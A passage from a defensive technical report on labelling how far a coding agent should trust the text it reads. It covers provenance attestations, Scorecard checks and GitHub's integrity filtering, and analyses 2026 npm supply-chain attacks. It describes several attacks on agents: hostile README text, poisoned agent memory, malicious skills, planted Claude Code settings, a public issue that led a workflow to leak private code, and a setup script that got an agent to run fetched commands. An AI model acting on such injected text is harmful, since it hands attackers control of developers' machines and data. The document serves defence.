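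A chain can also break after the verifier has accepted it. If a project deletes its repository or makes it private, the provenance points to a commit that outsiders can't inspect. According to GitHub (2023), npm checks for this when someone views a package's provenance on the npm website, and displays an error if the commit is gone. An agent that installs packages from the command line never opens that page, so its verifier has to do the check. The verifier could keep a copy of each commit it has verified, so that the agent could continue using a version after its repository disappears.

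### What the build levels cover

SLSA grades builds separately from source. The two sets of levels have similar names, so a user could easily read "SLSA Level 3" on a package as a claim about the people who wrote it.

| Build level | Main requirement | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The project supplies provenance | Someone could have made up the provenance |
| 2 | A hosted platform runs the build and authenticates the provenance | Code inside one build may interfere with another build or reach the signing identity |
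| 3 | The platform isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing keys out of their reach | The source may be hostile |

According to SLSA, at Level 2 the reader trusts each developer who can influence the build, and at Level 3 the reader trusts the build platform instead. But even a perfect Level 3 platform would package a malicious README unchanged, so no build level alone can raise the trust label of a file's text. Build levels affect the label only by showing whether the package came from the commit listed in its provenance.

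The verifier can often check directly that a documentation file came from the reviewed commit. Builds tend to copy documentation unchanged, so the verifier can compare the hash of the file in the package with the hash of the file at the expected path in the commit. If they match, the agent doesn't need to trust the build for that file and needs provenance only to find the right commit. Compiled code and web pages generated from the source won't match, so for those the verifier must rely on a Level 3 build or on someone who has independently rebuilt the package and got the same result.

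XZ Utils, a set of compression tools in most Linux distributions, is the best-known case of a release archive differing from its repository. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered a backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. The release archives contained a build script that wasn't in the Git repository. During a build, the script extracted hostile code from files disguised as test data. Comparing the archives with the repository would have exposed the script but not the disguised files, which were in both. The attacker had spent about two years earning co-maintainer status and could publish archives alone. Two-party review would have forced the other maintainer to look at the disguised files, but a reviewer could easily have approved a few unreadable compressed files.

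### TanStack: a genuine commit and a compromised build

In 2026 attackers repeatedly published malicious packages with valid provenance. In the TanStack attack of 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), which reports on the project's postmortem. They used a badly configured workflow to plant code in a cache of reusable files that the release workflow also used. The next time the release workflow ran, it loaded their code, which published the packages under the project's identity.

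The attestations correctly identified GitHub's hosted build service, the TanStack/router repository and the release workflow on the main branch. They did not show that code had entered through the cache or that both workflow runs had failed. SLSA notes that standard tools for verifying provenance don't check whether a run failed, and that an alert on packages published by failed runs could have caught the attack within minutes.

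Requiring a source VSA probably wouldn't have changed the label. The provenance pointed to the real main branch, and the attackers hadn't needed to add their code to that branch. If TanStack had published a Level 4 source VSA for that commit, all four links would have matched and the agent would have trusted the packages.

*Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the attackers added an obfuscated JavaScript file to the packages from a separate copy of the repository. A stricter rule about the build would have helped against this attack. Comparing the packages with the official commit should also have shown no match for the added file, so the file would have stayed untrusted. But the comparison wouldn't have raised an alarm, because many legitimate JavaScript packages also contain generated files that aren't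 in the source.

The alternative is to require Build Level 3 for such files, but researchers disagreed about whether TanStack had met it. Kurmi (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, reported on the day of the attack that the packages had valid Build Level 3 attestations. The SLSA project replied that the signatures were valid but that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. Level 3 forbids one build from poisoning another's cache, which happened in this attack. The SLSA project has the stronger case because it wrote the definition and the attack broke three of the Level 3 requirements.

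The dispute matters for an agent because a verifier can't take the build level from the provenance. The user's policy has to list builders and the highest level the user accepts for each, much like the caps on source VSA signers. A policy based on the early reports would have listed GitHub's standard builder at Level 3, and an agent using it would have trusted the malicious files.

### keyv and GHAPPIER: faithful builds of hostile source

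The attack on keyv, a widely used JavaScript caching library, instead started in the project's own repository. On 4 August 2026 someone added malicious files there, and the project's workflow built and published them. Snyk's *Inside the keyv npm Compromise* (2026) identified 11 malicious releases of keyv and related packages. npm had recorded about 620 million downloads of keyv in the previous 30 days, but the malicious versions were available for a much shorter time, so that figure doesn't show how many computers the attack reached.

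The attestation for keyv 6.0.0 correctly recorded that the project's workflow had built the package from the project's repository. The malicious files were in the tagged source, so comparing the package's files with that source would have shown a match, and a Level 3 platform would have built the same package. The attestation did not record whether anyone authorized to change keyv had approved the change. npm published the release about half an hour after the attacker wrote the commit.

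In this case, a review requirement would have changed the label, because an attacker with one stolen account can't supply a second trusted person. Source Level 3 might not have been enough, because the commit included a test that ran the malicious program. A rule that all tests must pass would have executed the malware instead of stopping it.

Requiring Level 4 would also have excluded keyv's legitimate releases. Public reports name only one maintainer for this family of packages, and a project with a single maintainer can't reach Level 4. The rule is still safe, but an agent that applied it would have given the malicious release the same untrusted label as every earlier version, so the label wouldn't have signaled an attack.

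The attackers also targeted coding agents. Snyk found a second commit in the repository that added settings to make Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, run a program at the start of each session. The software that runs the agent reads these settings itself, so the attack doesn't depend on the model's response and isn't a prompt injection. GitHub marked the commit as "verified", which shows that GitHub signed it but not that the maintainer had approved it. An agent should therefore have a label for a project's settings before it loads them, because the hostile program may already have run by the first tool call.

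The worm then spread to other people's packages. Endor Labs, which verified 1,136 malicious versions of 384 packages, reports that these later versions were typically published with stolen npm tokens and without provenance. A basic rule that every package must have provenance would have left most of them untrusted, but it would have failed against the first wave, which included the most popular packages.

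The GHAPPIER campaign in September, whose attestation is still in Sigstore's log, used the same method on a smaller scale. The package was an MCP server, a program that gives AI agents access to a tool or data source. Infosecurity Magazine, citing the security company CloudSEK, reports that the attacker controlled a maintainer's account for 105 minutes on 9 September. The malicious version was the latest release for just under 36 minutes.

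The package's attestation correctly identified the workflow and the attacker's commit. It didn't show that the commit came from a stolen account, which neither GitHub nor npm knew at the time. The attacker could push directly to the main branch, so the project evidently didn't enforce two-party review there. Source Level 4 requires that review, so an accurate source VSA could not have reported it. A policy requiring Level 4 would have kept the package untrusted.

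The attacker also left a warning sign that an agent could detect without a source VSA. They edited the release workflow to run on any push, then rewrote it 14 minutes later so it could publish without a person present. CloudSEK recommends alerts for changes to a release workflow's triggers. A verifier could store the hash of the workflow file from the last version it accepted and ask a person to review the file if the hash changes. This would produce some false alarms, but projects probably change their release workflows much less often than their code.

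### Whether provenance failed

After keyv, SC Media's commentary *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* argued that provenance "worked perfectly, but the attack still won". It says the industry adopted provenance as a check on how software travels from source to user, then began to treat it as a check on intent. Attackers got past this check in other cases besides the three above and the Red Hat attack in June. Microsoft (2026) describes malicious AsyncAPI packages in July with valid provenance from unauthorised commits, and Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten more malicious versions with valid provenance in late August.

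SLSA's account of the TanStack attack, published before most of these cases, acknowledges that valid provenance did not protect users. It also says that no policy applied to the attestation afterwards could have recovered from hostile code inside a trusted build. It argues that provenance has a narrower purpose. Level 2 provenance ties a package to its official source, so an attacker who registers an impostor package can't produce provenance from the real repository. SLSA's source levels and its stricter build level cover other attacks, but only if a policy requires them.

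This defence is mostly convincing, and the three cases support it. The table below shows the label each malicious package would have received under four increasingly strict policies, assuming that TanStack had a Level 4 source VSA for its genuine commit and that the attackers could not find a second trusted person to approve their changes.

| Policy | TanStack | keyv | GHAPPIER |
|---|---|---|---|
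| Any valid provenance | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
| The expected repository and workflow as well | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
| Source Level 4 as well | Trusted | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Build Level 3 or a matching source file as well | Untrusted | Untrusted | Untrusted |

The second row shows where provenance disappointed people most. Checking the repository and workflow is good practice and stops impostors, but all three attackers used the project's real repository and workflow.

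According to SLSA, a Level 3 platform would have prevented the cache attack. This proves less than it seems to, because Level 3 forbids cache poisoning by definition. The harder question is how a project gets such a platform. On GitHub, the current route is to call a shared reusable workflow instead of writing one's own. By SLSA's own account, this moves trust to whoever controls the shared workflow. If that workflow loaded files from the same shared cache, it would presumably be open to the same attack, so a user should check how it handles caches before listing it at Level 3.

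The AsyncAPI case exposes a possible gap in the third row too. The attackers stole a bot's access token and used it to push commits to branches that published automatically. If AsyncAPI had exempted this bot from review under SLSA's exception for trusted robots, a Level 4 claim might still have been valid after the attack. A user who relies on Level 4 should therefore treat an exempt bot with a long-lived token almost like a maintainer who works without review.

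SLSA also suggests relying on rebuilders, independent parties who build the same source on their own systems. For TanStack, a clean rebuild would have lacked the added file, and comparing the two packages would have exposed the attack. For keyv, a rebuilder would have reproduced the malware exactly. Rebuilding can therefore replace trust in the original build, but not review of the source.

### How many packages have provenance

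Most packages fail at the second link because their latest release has no attestation for a verifier to check. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (August 2026) looked for attestations on the latest releases of packages in npm, PyPI, crates.io (for Rust) and RubyGems. The share of packages that had one ranged from 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry.

SLSA provenance is only slightly more common among the most popular packages. An informal count in April 2026 found it for the latest version of six of the 50 most downloaded packages on npm, or 12%. Both figures cover only the latest version, but projects often stay on an older one. If zonemath adopted attestations with version 2.5.0, tidecast's copy of 2.4.0 would still have none.

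The third link is also a problem for many packages. In the same study, 14.7% to 42.4% of packages, depending on the registry, had no valid source repository address. Where the registry does list a repository, the verifier shouldn't accept it as the expected one without confirmation from elsewhere, because the package's publisher usually supplies the address.

If tidecast grew to 100 dependencies typical of their registry, between two and seven would have build provenance. A complete chain also needs a source VSA, and so few projects publish one that the expected number of complete chains is close to zero. For now, an agent that trusts only complete chains would treat the documentation of nearly every public package as untrusted.

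Build provenance should become more common with little effort from maintainers, because GitHub (2025) announced that npm packages using trusted publishing would get it automatically. Source VSAs have no comparable default, so the gap between the second link and the fourth will probably widen. The 2026 attacks suggest that missing source evidence is a worse problem than missing build provenance, since in keyv and GHAPPIER the build record was accurate but there was no evidence of who had agreed to the source.

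The tidecast maintainers can label zonemath's documentation without waiting for zonemath to publish anything. One of them can copy the relevant pages into the tidecast repository and the other can review them, so that tidecast's own source VSA covers the copy. In effect, people the user already trusts have endorsed that particular text. They would have to repeat the review whenever they updated the pages, which is practical for a few important dependencies but not for 100. A company could do the same for its internal packages on a larger scale, because it controls the repositories and the build service and can require all four links.

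## Using OpenSSF Scorecard when a repository publishes no attestations

An agent that opens a typical public repository will find no source VSA, so the files keep the lowest label. OpenSSF Scorecard can still assess the repository, because it needs no cooperation from the project. Its results can help a user decide which repositories an agent should open, but they are poor evidence about any particular file.

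### How Scorecard calculates a score

Scorecard reads a repository's files and queries GitHub or GitLab about its settings and recent history. It runs 18 checks by default, scores each from 0 to 10, and takes an average that OpenSSF weights by risk:

```
weight    = 10 (critical), 7.5 (high), 5 (medium), 2.5 (low)
total     = sum(weight × score) / sum(weight)
```

A check returns -1 when it lacks the evidence to reach a result, and the published totals match this formula only if it leaves those checks out. For example, OpenSSF (2026) gave Scorecard's own repository a 9 in April, although the Branch-Protection check returned -1 because the access token couldn't read some of the rules. If that check had scored 0, the total would have been about 8.3. A project can therefore get a higher total when Scorecard can't read a setting than when it reads a bad one.

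Anyone can run Scorecard on a public repository. OpenSSF also scans a million important projects every week and publishes the results, which researchers use heavily. For example, the 2022 study *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* used them to obtain scores for 767,389 npm packages and 191,158 PyPI packages.

Projects can display their score as a badge in the README, but an agent's verifier should ignore badges. The badge is an image whose URL contains a repository's name, so an attacker could put a higher-scoring project's badge in a malicious repository's README.

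### Five checks that bear on who can change the text

Most Scorecard checks, such as whether a project has a licence, don't help with trust labels, but the five below are more relevant. The scoring rules come from OpenSSF's documentation, except for Code-Review, where recent results differ from it.

| Check | What it inspects | How it assigns points | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-Review | About the last 30 commits | In proportion to the share of changes that someone reviewed | Older changes |
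| Branch-Protection | Current rules on the main and release branches | Five tiers, worth 3, 6, 8, 9 and 10 | Up to five settings, without administrator access |
| Dangerous-Workflow | Current workflow files | 10 if none contains a known dangerous pattern | Other flaws in the workflows |
| Token-Permissions | Permissions declared in the workflow files | 10 if access is read-only by default and only single jobs can write | GitHub's own read-only setting |
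| Signed-Releases | Names of files attached to the last five releases | 8 if every release has a signature file, 10 if every release has a provenance file | Whether the signatures are valid |

According to the documentation, the Code-Review check deducts 7 points for one unreviewed change by a person and 10 for several. Ecosyste.ms (2025) lists a project that scored 3 because two of its six recent changes had approval, but the documented deductions would have given it a 0.

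The check also counts a change as reviewed if one person committed it and another merged it. A stranger's change therefore counts as reviewed when a single maintainer merges it, which falls short of SLSA's two-party rule. Scorecard can also miss reviews that took place. OpenSSF's *v5.0.0-rc2* fixed a fault that had stopped Scorecard from reading reviews in Phabricator, a separate review tool.

Branch-Protection is closer to what an agent needs because it checks the branch's rules directly. A project scores 3 if it prevents anyone from deleting the branch or rewriting its history, 6 if it also requires one approval, and 8 if it also requires a test to pass. Requiring two approvals and a review from the code owners raises the score to 9. The project earns the tenth point by cancelling old approvals after new commits and applying the rules to administrators.

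With GitHub's older branch protection settings, an outsider can't see whether the rules bind administrators or whether new commits cancel earlier approvals. Scorecard then awards points as if the project met these requirements, so an outsider could see a score of 10 for a project whose administrators can bypass the rules. GitHub's newer repository rules make these settings visible to everyone.

The Branch-Protection check sometimes produces no score because the token that GitHub gives a workflow by default can't read the necessary data. OpenSSF suggests that maintainers create a separate token. In spring 2026, the published results for Scorecard itself and for slsa-verifier, SLSA's tool for checking provenance, had no Branch-Protection score.

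The Dangerous-Workflow check looks for two patterns. In one, a workflow with access to the repository's secrets downloads code from an outsider's pull request. In the other, a workflow inserts untrusted text, such as an issue title, into a script that may execute it. The second pattern resembles prompt injection, but the documented check covers only text that a script might run, not an issue title that a workflow passes to a language model.

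### Two repositories with the same total

Suppose zonemath publishes no attestations, and the agent could use a rival library called hourshift instead. Counting only the five checks above, their results might be:

| Check | Weight | zonemath | hourshift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-Review | 7.5 | 10 | 0 |
| Branch-Protection | 7.5 | 8 | 0 |
| Dangerous-Workflow | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Token-Permissions | 7.5 | 0 | 10 |
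| Signed-Releases | 7.5 | 0 | 8 |
| Weighted sum | 40 | 235 | 235 |
| Total (sum divided by 40) | | 5.9 | 5.9 |

Zonemath requires an approval for every change. Hourshift has a single maintainer who can push anything, but it signs its releases and restricts its workflows. A policy that accepted any repository with a total score above 5 would treat the two alike, and projects can reach the same total in many more ways through the other 13 checks. OpenSSF warns that the total doesn't show which practices a project follows.

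Scorecard's total can combine very different results. In May 2026, OpenSSF (2026) gave slsa-verifier a total of 7.4, with 10 for Code-Review, 0 for Maintained, and 0 for Vulnerabilities, where it found 85 known vulnerabilities. Code-Review and Vulnerabilities have the same weight in the total, although the review result matters much more for an agent about to read the project's README.

### Using structured results in a verifier policy

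A verifier policy should therefore ignore the total score and use individual findings. *Beyond Scores with OpenSSF Scorecard* (Korczynski, Korczynski and colleagues, 2024) introduced structured results, a feature that exposes these findings. It divides each check into probes, small tests that each cover one behaviour, such as whether the project has archived its repository. Each probe returns one or more findings, usually True or False, in a machine-readable file.

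Using the probe names that OpenSSF (2025) lists, a policy for zonemath might be:

```
repository                               tidal-libs/zonemath
requiresApproversForPullRequests         True
branchProtectionAppliesToAdmins          True
dismissesStaleReviews                    True
hasDangerousWorkflowUntrustedCheckout    False
hasDangerousWorkflowScriptInjection      False
any other outcome, or no finding         ask a person
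```

The first three probes cover who can change the main branch, and the last two cover ways an outsider could get around those rules. The policy leaves out Signed-Releases because a file with the right name isn't evidence of anything until someone verifies the signature. It also leaves out the Code-Review probe, which checks whether a sample of changes was reviewed, not whether the project requires review.

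An agent's verifier has to treat a missing result as a failure. Korczynski and colleagues give a short script that is supposed to print "Accept" if a project uses a particular testing service and "Deny" otherwise. If the project uses a different service, however, the script skips the finding and prints neither word. The verifier should also check whether each probe is marked stable, since the meaning of an experimental probe can change.

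*Scorecard v6* (justaugustus, 2026), a plan the project adopted in March, would add the labels PASS, FAIL and UNKNOWN alongside the scores, which may make missing evidence more obvious. The change the project merged contained only documentation, so it gives a verifier nothing to use yet.

### Evidence about a repository and evidence about a revision

A source VSA reports the level that one revision met, based on the controls that applied when the change entered the branch. A Scorecard result does not report this, although it can look similar. It names a commit, and according to OpenSSF's *Releases*, version 5.2.0 can write the result as an in-toto statement. However, the commit only identifies the snapshot that Scorecard examined. The review result describes a run of recent changes, and the branch rules are those in force on the day of the scan.

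Suppose reviewers approved 27 of zonemath's last 30 changes. That 90% review rate is not the probability that someone reviewed the file the agent is reading. If nobody has edited the file for 200 commits, the sample contains no information about it. If someone edited it last week, the edit could be one of the three that nobody reviewed. An attacker would also try to avoid review, so the rate for ordinary changes is a poor guide to hostile ones.

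A perfect approval rate has the same problem. Suppose an attacker steals a maintainer's account and pushes one hostile line to the documentation without review. The score drops slightly, since 29 of the last 30 changes have approval. After another 30 reviewed commits, the attacker's commit leaves the sample and the score returns to 10, but the hostile line is still in the file.

The period the sample covers also varies widely between projects. A busy project can make 30 commits in a day, but slsa-verifier had made only one in the 90 days before its scan, so its sample must go back much further. Weekly scans are also too infrequent for attacks as brief as GHAPPIER.

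### What studies of Scorecard have found

*Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (2026) ran Scorecard on 5,937 research software repositories and found a median total of 2.9, compared with 3.9 for Apache Software Foundation projects. The study attributes the gap mainly to research projects adopting fewer of the practices Scorecard checks for, not to missing data. A policy with a minimum total of 3.5 would therefore exclude at least half of the research projects but accept at least half of the Apache ones.

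A low maintenance score doesn't always indicate neglect. *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026) cites an analysis in which 75.9% of PyPI packages scored 0 for maintenance. Some of these are surely abandoned, but others may be finished. OpenSSF's example of finished software is a library that determines whether a number is even.

Evidence on security outcomes is inconclusive. *Assumptions to Evidence* (2025) found in a regression that npm packages with higher total practice scores had fewer vulnerabilities. Its causal analysis did not establish whether better practices made projects fix problems faster or slower, probably because the projects differed in other ways. Counts of known vulnerabilities also depend on how hard people look for them, so the regression result is weak evidence that the practices made the software safer.

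None of these studies measured prompt injection. A vulnerability is usually an accident in the code, but a prompt injection is text that someone placed on purpose, so findings about vulnerabilities may not apply to prompt injection. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) comes closer to agents by rating 222 open-source MCP servers, using its own method instead of Scorecard. It found at least one weakness in 86% of them, including weaknesses in how servers handle prompts. But these are software flaws, and a server without them could still have a hostile README.

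### Uses that don't raise a label

The safest way to use Scorecard is to choose which repositories an agent may open. If several libraries could convert tidecast's time zones, the user could have the agent consider only those that pass the policy above. Wrongly rejecting a library does little harm when there are alternatives. The files the agent opens remain untrusted, so accepting a bad library gives an attacker no extra permissions. The main drawback is that the policy excludes every project with a single maintainer, however careful that person is.

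Scorecard can also lower a label based on other evidence. For example, a company might trust every file in certain repositories because it knows their maintainers. If Scorecard finds that one of these repositories has a workflow that runs outsiders' code with access to secrets, an outsider may be able to change its files. The verifier can then treat those files as untrusted until a person has investigated. A false alarm is inconvenient but safe, because a lower label never permits an action that a higher one would have blocked.

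The third use is to prompt a person to review the repository. A sudden change is more informative for this than a steady low score. If zonemath required an approval in March and no longer does in April, the reason may be innocent, such as a maintainer leaving, but someone should read the changes made since March before the agent relies on them.

### Whether a good result should ever raise a label

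There is a reasonable case for raising labels based on some Scorecard findings. Source VSAs are so rare that a user who relies on them alone might find the labels unworkable and switch them off. Branch-Protection also reads much the same GitHub rules as source-tool. If those rules require approval for every change to zonemath, it seems wasteful to ignore this because nobody signed a statement about it.

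The case against raising labels based on a score is stronger for repositories that the user doesn't control. The protection rules may have been added after the text was written, and an outsider may not be able to see who is exempt from them. An attacker could also get a good score, and therefore a higher label, by creating a repository, turning on every protection, and approving each change from a second account. OpenSSF warns that a reviewer may be the same person using a "sock puppet" account. The maintenance check requires a repository to be more than 90 days old, but this would only delay a patient attacker.

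This last objection doesn't apply if the user has approved a specific repository and its maintainers. Even then, a scan shows only that the rules were active when it ran. A user with administrator access could check the rules after every push, but source-tool already does that and signs the result. For anyone else's repository, a good Scorecard result is at most a reason for a person to read the file and consider endorsing it.

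## Content that attestations do not cover

Even if every project published a source VSA, an agent would still read text that isn't in any commit, such as the stranger's comment on the tidecast bug. That comment may be the most useful thing the agent reads before fixing the bug.

### What could carry a signature

An in-toto statement can cover anything that has a digest, so the format rarely limits what can be attested. Finding a signer who knows where a piece of text came from is harder. The assessments below are based on what the SLSA, in-toto and Sigstore formats can express, not on a count of published statements.

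| Input | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Issues, comments and pull-request descriptions | Could be made | GitHub knows which account posted the text and could sign its digest |
| Unmerged branches | Exists in some cases | Authors can sign commits, but a source VSA normally covers only protected branches |
| Build logs | Could be made | Build provenance covers the package, and the build platform could sign the log too |
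| Web pages | No natural signer | Pages change between visits and often mix text from several authors |
| Tool descriptions | Exists in some cases | A package attestation covers descriptions inside the package, but not those a remote server sends |
| Separately installed agent skills | Exists in some cases | A skill kept in Git can have the same statements as other files |
| Uncommitted files | No natural signer | Many programs can write to the working directory |
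| Agent memory | No natural signer | Only the program that runs the agent knows what the agent had read when it saved a note |

A build log is easy to sign, but choosing its trust label is harder because outsiders can influence its text. Suppose a stranger opens a pull request on tidecast, a test fails, and the agent reads the log. GitHub ran the build, so its signature could show that the build printed the text in the log. But test programs usually print the name of each failing test, and the stranger chose that name. The log should therefore get the lowest label of anything that could have influenced the output, which makes every log from a stranger's pull request untrusted.

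Uncommitted files have a similar problem because a file on disk doesn't record who wrote it. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes research by Elad Meged of Novee Security on OpenAI's Codex CLI. When several stages of a workflow shared a folder, a later stage treated what an earlier one had written as trusted. The program that runs the agent could avoid this by treating every file as untrusted unless it matches an attested commit.

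Agent memory is text that an agent saves for later sessions. For example, GitHub (2026) describes a daily agent called jsweep that keeps a list of the scripts it has already cleaned up. Suppose the tidecast agent reads the stranger's comment on Monday and saves a note that zonemath should come from a different site. On Tuesday a new session reads the note before anything else. If memory counts as trusted, the lowest-label rule will not stop the attack on Tuesday. Each note therefore needs to keep the context label of the session that wrote it. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) of 30 March announced "integrity-isolated cache storage" for its agents, which presumably separates notes from runs with different trust levels.

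An MCP server gives the model a description of what each tool does. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, points out that the server has to declare the types of its inputs and outputs but not what it can do to the machine, so a tool described as a file search could also run commands. MCPShield stores hashes of MCP server configurations to detect changes. This helps if someone examined the original configuration, but the hashes don't cover the answers that the server sends later.

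### How GitHub filters issues and comments

GitHub Agentic Workflows offers a working alternative for issues and comments. Maintainers describe a task in a Markdown file, and GitHub's software turns it into a workflow that runs a coding agent. A feature called integrity filtering uses GitHub's own records to decide which items the agent may see. It needs no signatures. GitHub's documentation defines five levels:

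| Level | What qualifies | Example from tidecast |
|---|---|---|
| merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them | A commit on main |
| approved | Items from owners, members and collaborators, pull requests from branches inside a public repository, everything in private repositories, and trusted bots | A comment by Ada |
| unapproved | Items from past contributors and first-time contributors to the repository | A comment by someone whose fix Ben merged last year |
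| none | Items from people with no history in the project | The stranger's comment |
| blocked | Items from accounts that the project has blocked | A comment by a known spammer |

A project sets the minimum level in the workflow file:

```
tools:
  github:
    allowed-repos: ["harbour-tools/tidecast"]
    min-integrity: approved
```

A gateway between the agent and GitHub then removes every item below the minimum before the model receives it, and logs each removal. Since version 0.60.0, the default minimum for public repositories has been `approved`, according to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) of 18 March. Private repositories have no automatic filter.

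Under the lowest-label rule, the tidecast agent could read the stranger's comment but would then lose some of its permissions. GitHub's filter hides the comment instead, so the agent keeps its permissions but doesn't see the stranger's theory of the bug.

A maintainer can restore the comment by endorsing it. A project can choose labels, such as "agent-approved", that raise an issue or pull request to approved. It can also turn on reactions, so that a thumbs-up or heart endorses a single comment. According to GitHub's *Example*, only reactions from owners, members and collaborators count by default.

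GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, a post by GitHub's research group, gives the order of evaluation:

1. The author's relationship to the repository sets the starting level.
2. If the project lists the author as a trusted user or bot, the item rises to approved.
3. An approval label raises the item to approved.
4. An endorsement reaction raises the item to approved.
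5. A disapproval reaction, such as a thumbs-down, caps the item at a level that the project chooses, which is none by default.
6. If the project has blocked the author, the gateway always removes the item.

If Ada gives the stranger's comment a thumbs-up, it rises from none to approved. If Ben gives it a thumbs-down, it returns to none, whichever of them reacted first.

The documentation also describes refusal labels, which lower an item to "none" and override approval labels and trusted users. It doesn't specify whether a thumbs-up can override a refusal label, so a project that uses both should test them together.

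### Limits of the filter

GitHub Next acknowledges two main limits. The filter trusts maintainers' accounts, so hostile comments from a stolen account still count as approved. It also tracks private data but does not stop it leaking between repositories. In July 2026, Levi reported in *GitLost* that a public issue had led an agentic workflow to post a private repository's contents in a public comment.

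The documented rules appear to leave other gaps:

- **Later edits.** An endorsement applies to a comment or issue, and the documentation mentions no check that the text is still what the maintainer approved. If an edit doesn't cancel the endorsement, the stranger could add an instruction after Ada's thumbs-up. Merged pull requests may have the same weakness, because GitHub lets authors edit their descriptions after the merge.
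- **Automatic labels.** If a triage agent can apply the approval label, a hostile issue could persuade the agent to approve it. A project should reserve that label for people.
- **Unreviewed commits.** GitHub Next recommends the merged level for code review agents because the content has passed through review. But a maintainer who can push directly to main can put unreviewed text at that level, so it doesn't imply SLSA's two-party rule.
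- **Setup steps.** A simpler filter covers GitHub queries that a workflow makes before the agent starts. It ignores blocked users and refusal labels, so a setup script could save text to disk that the main filter would have removed.

GitHub (2026) described integrity filtering as part of the public preview of GitHub Agentic Workflows on 11 June. Version 0.88.4, released in early September, began to generate integrity and confidentiality policies automatically for workflows that log in through a GitHub App. This may be a step towards preventing leaks, although GitHub doesn't claim in the release note that it stops them. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, dates the full release to 28 October.

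The full release of GitHub Agentic Workflows still needs careful configuration. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), agents have read-only access by default and separate jobs make any changes, but these protections don't cover workflows with direct write permission or custom jobs.

### Platform labels and portable signed labels

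GitHub's labels cover the text that source attestations don't cover, and a maintainer can endorse a comment with one click. Signed statements also work for people who don't use GitHub's agent software.

| | GitHub's labels | Signed attestations |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Issues, comments, pull requests and commits on GitHub | Mainly commits and packages, and only where a project publishes statements |
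| Work for a public project | None for the default filter | Setting up rules and a signing workflow |
| Independent checking | The reader relies on GitHub's answer when the agent runs | Anyone with the trusted keys can check the signature, often offline |
| Link to exact bytes | No documented link | A digest |
| Dependence on GitHub | Complete | Partial, since source-tool also relies on GitHub's rules and login tokens |

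Depending on GitHub adds little risk for a team whose agents already run there. GitHub hosts the code and runs the agent, so an attacker who controlled its servers would have easier ways to cause harm than changing a comment's label. The dependence matters more to someone who runs an agent on their own computer, works with several hosting platforms, or wants to investigate an old incident without relying on GitHub's records.

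GitHub could combine the advantages by signing its answer. A statement about the stranger's comment might contain:

```
subject      sha256: 3ad0...   (raw text of the comment)
repository   <permanent ID of tidecast>
author       <permanent ID of the account>
role         none
endorsed by  Ada, 2026-10-06, 09:40 UTC
signer       GitHub
```

Any later edit would change the digest and cancel the endorsement. The endorsement would also cover any hidden HTML comments, so GitHub would need to show Ada the raw text before she approved it.

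GitHub already records some of this information in a weaker form. Its *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* defines an integrity level for each run and a hash of the run's filter settings. The hash is eight hexadecimal characters long, which allows about 4.3 billion values. That is enough to tell configurations apart but too few to stop someone from constructing a different policy with the same hash. The specification also allows a footer to record which workflow created an item, but without a signature, another program can't distinguish a genuine footer from a copy.

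### Harmful content that arrives at run time

Labels on files can also miss instructions that a program fetches while it runs. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, demonstrated this in June for 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security team. They asked Claude Code to set up an unfamiliar project whose files looked ordinary. The agent hit an error with an instruction to run an initialisation command, and ran it. A setup script then fetched a value from outside the repository and executed it without the agent seeing it, which gave the researchers control of a command line under the developer's account.

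Hall and Engelbrecht describe the repository as containing no malicious code. The final command was not in the repository, but the repository did contain the script that executed whatever it fetched, and a careful reviewer could have objected to that script. Hall and Engelbrecht showed that the attack works but did not measure how often it succeeds.

A source attestation wouldn't have helped much. Even if the repository had an accurate Level 4 statement, the attacker could have changed the fetched value at any time without making a commit, so the commit's digest would have stayed the same.

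A default label of untrusted would have helped more. After the agent read the first file, its context label would have dropped to 0, so a policy could have required a person's approval before the agent ran the project's scripts. But the developer might well have approved, because they had just asked the agent to set up the project. Hall and Engelbrecht therefore recommend that agents show what a setup command will run, including anything its scripts fetch.

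In a trusted repository, the lowest-label rule wouldn't have triggered, because it tracks text that enters the model's context and the fetched value went straight from the network to the command line. Blocking this route requires controls on programs as well as on text. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats limits on network access as mandatory, along with blocking writes to configuration files and outside the project folder. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) adds that agents should run without access to the developer's full set of credentials.

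### Signing agent skills and prompts

An agent skill is a packaged set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Users often install skills separately from any project. In early 2026 the marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, required no signature or review before publication. Bhardwaj reports that Koi Security found that 341 of the 2,857 skills then listed (12%) were malicious, and that 335 of those 341 came from a single campaign.

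Existing formats can already sign a skill. A publisher could keep the skill in a Git repository and attest the commit, which would cover every file. Signing only the main instruction file would leave out the skill's other files, where attackers can hide instructions. Attesting the commit also works for a prompt that a team keeps in a file. For an instruction that a user issues directly, the closest design is the single-use owner attestation in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*.

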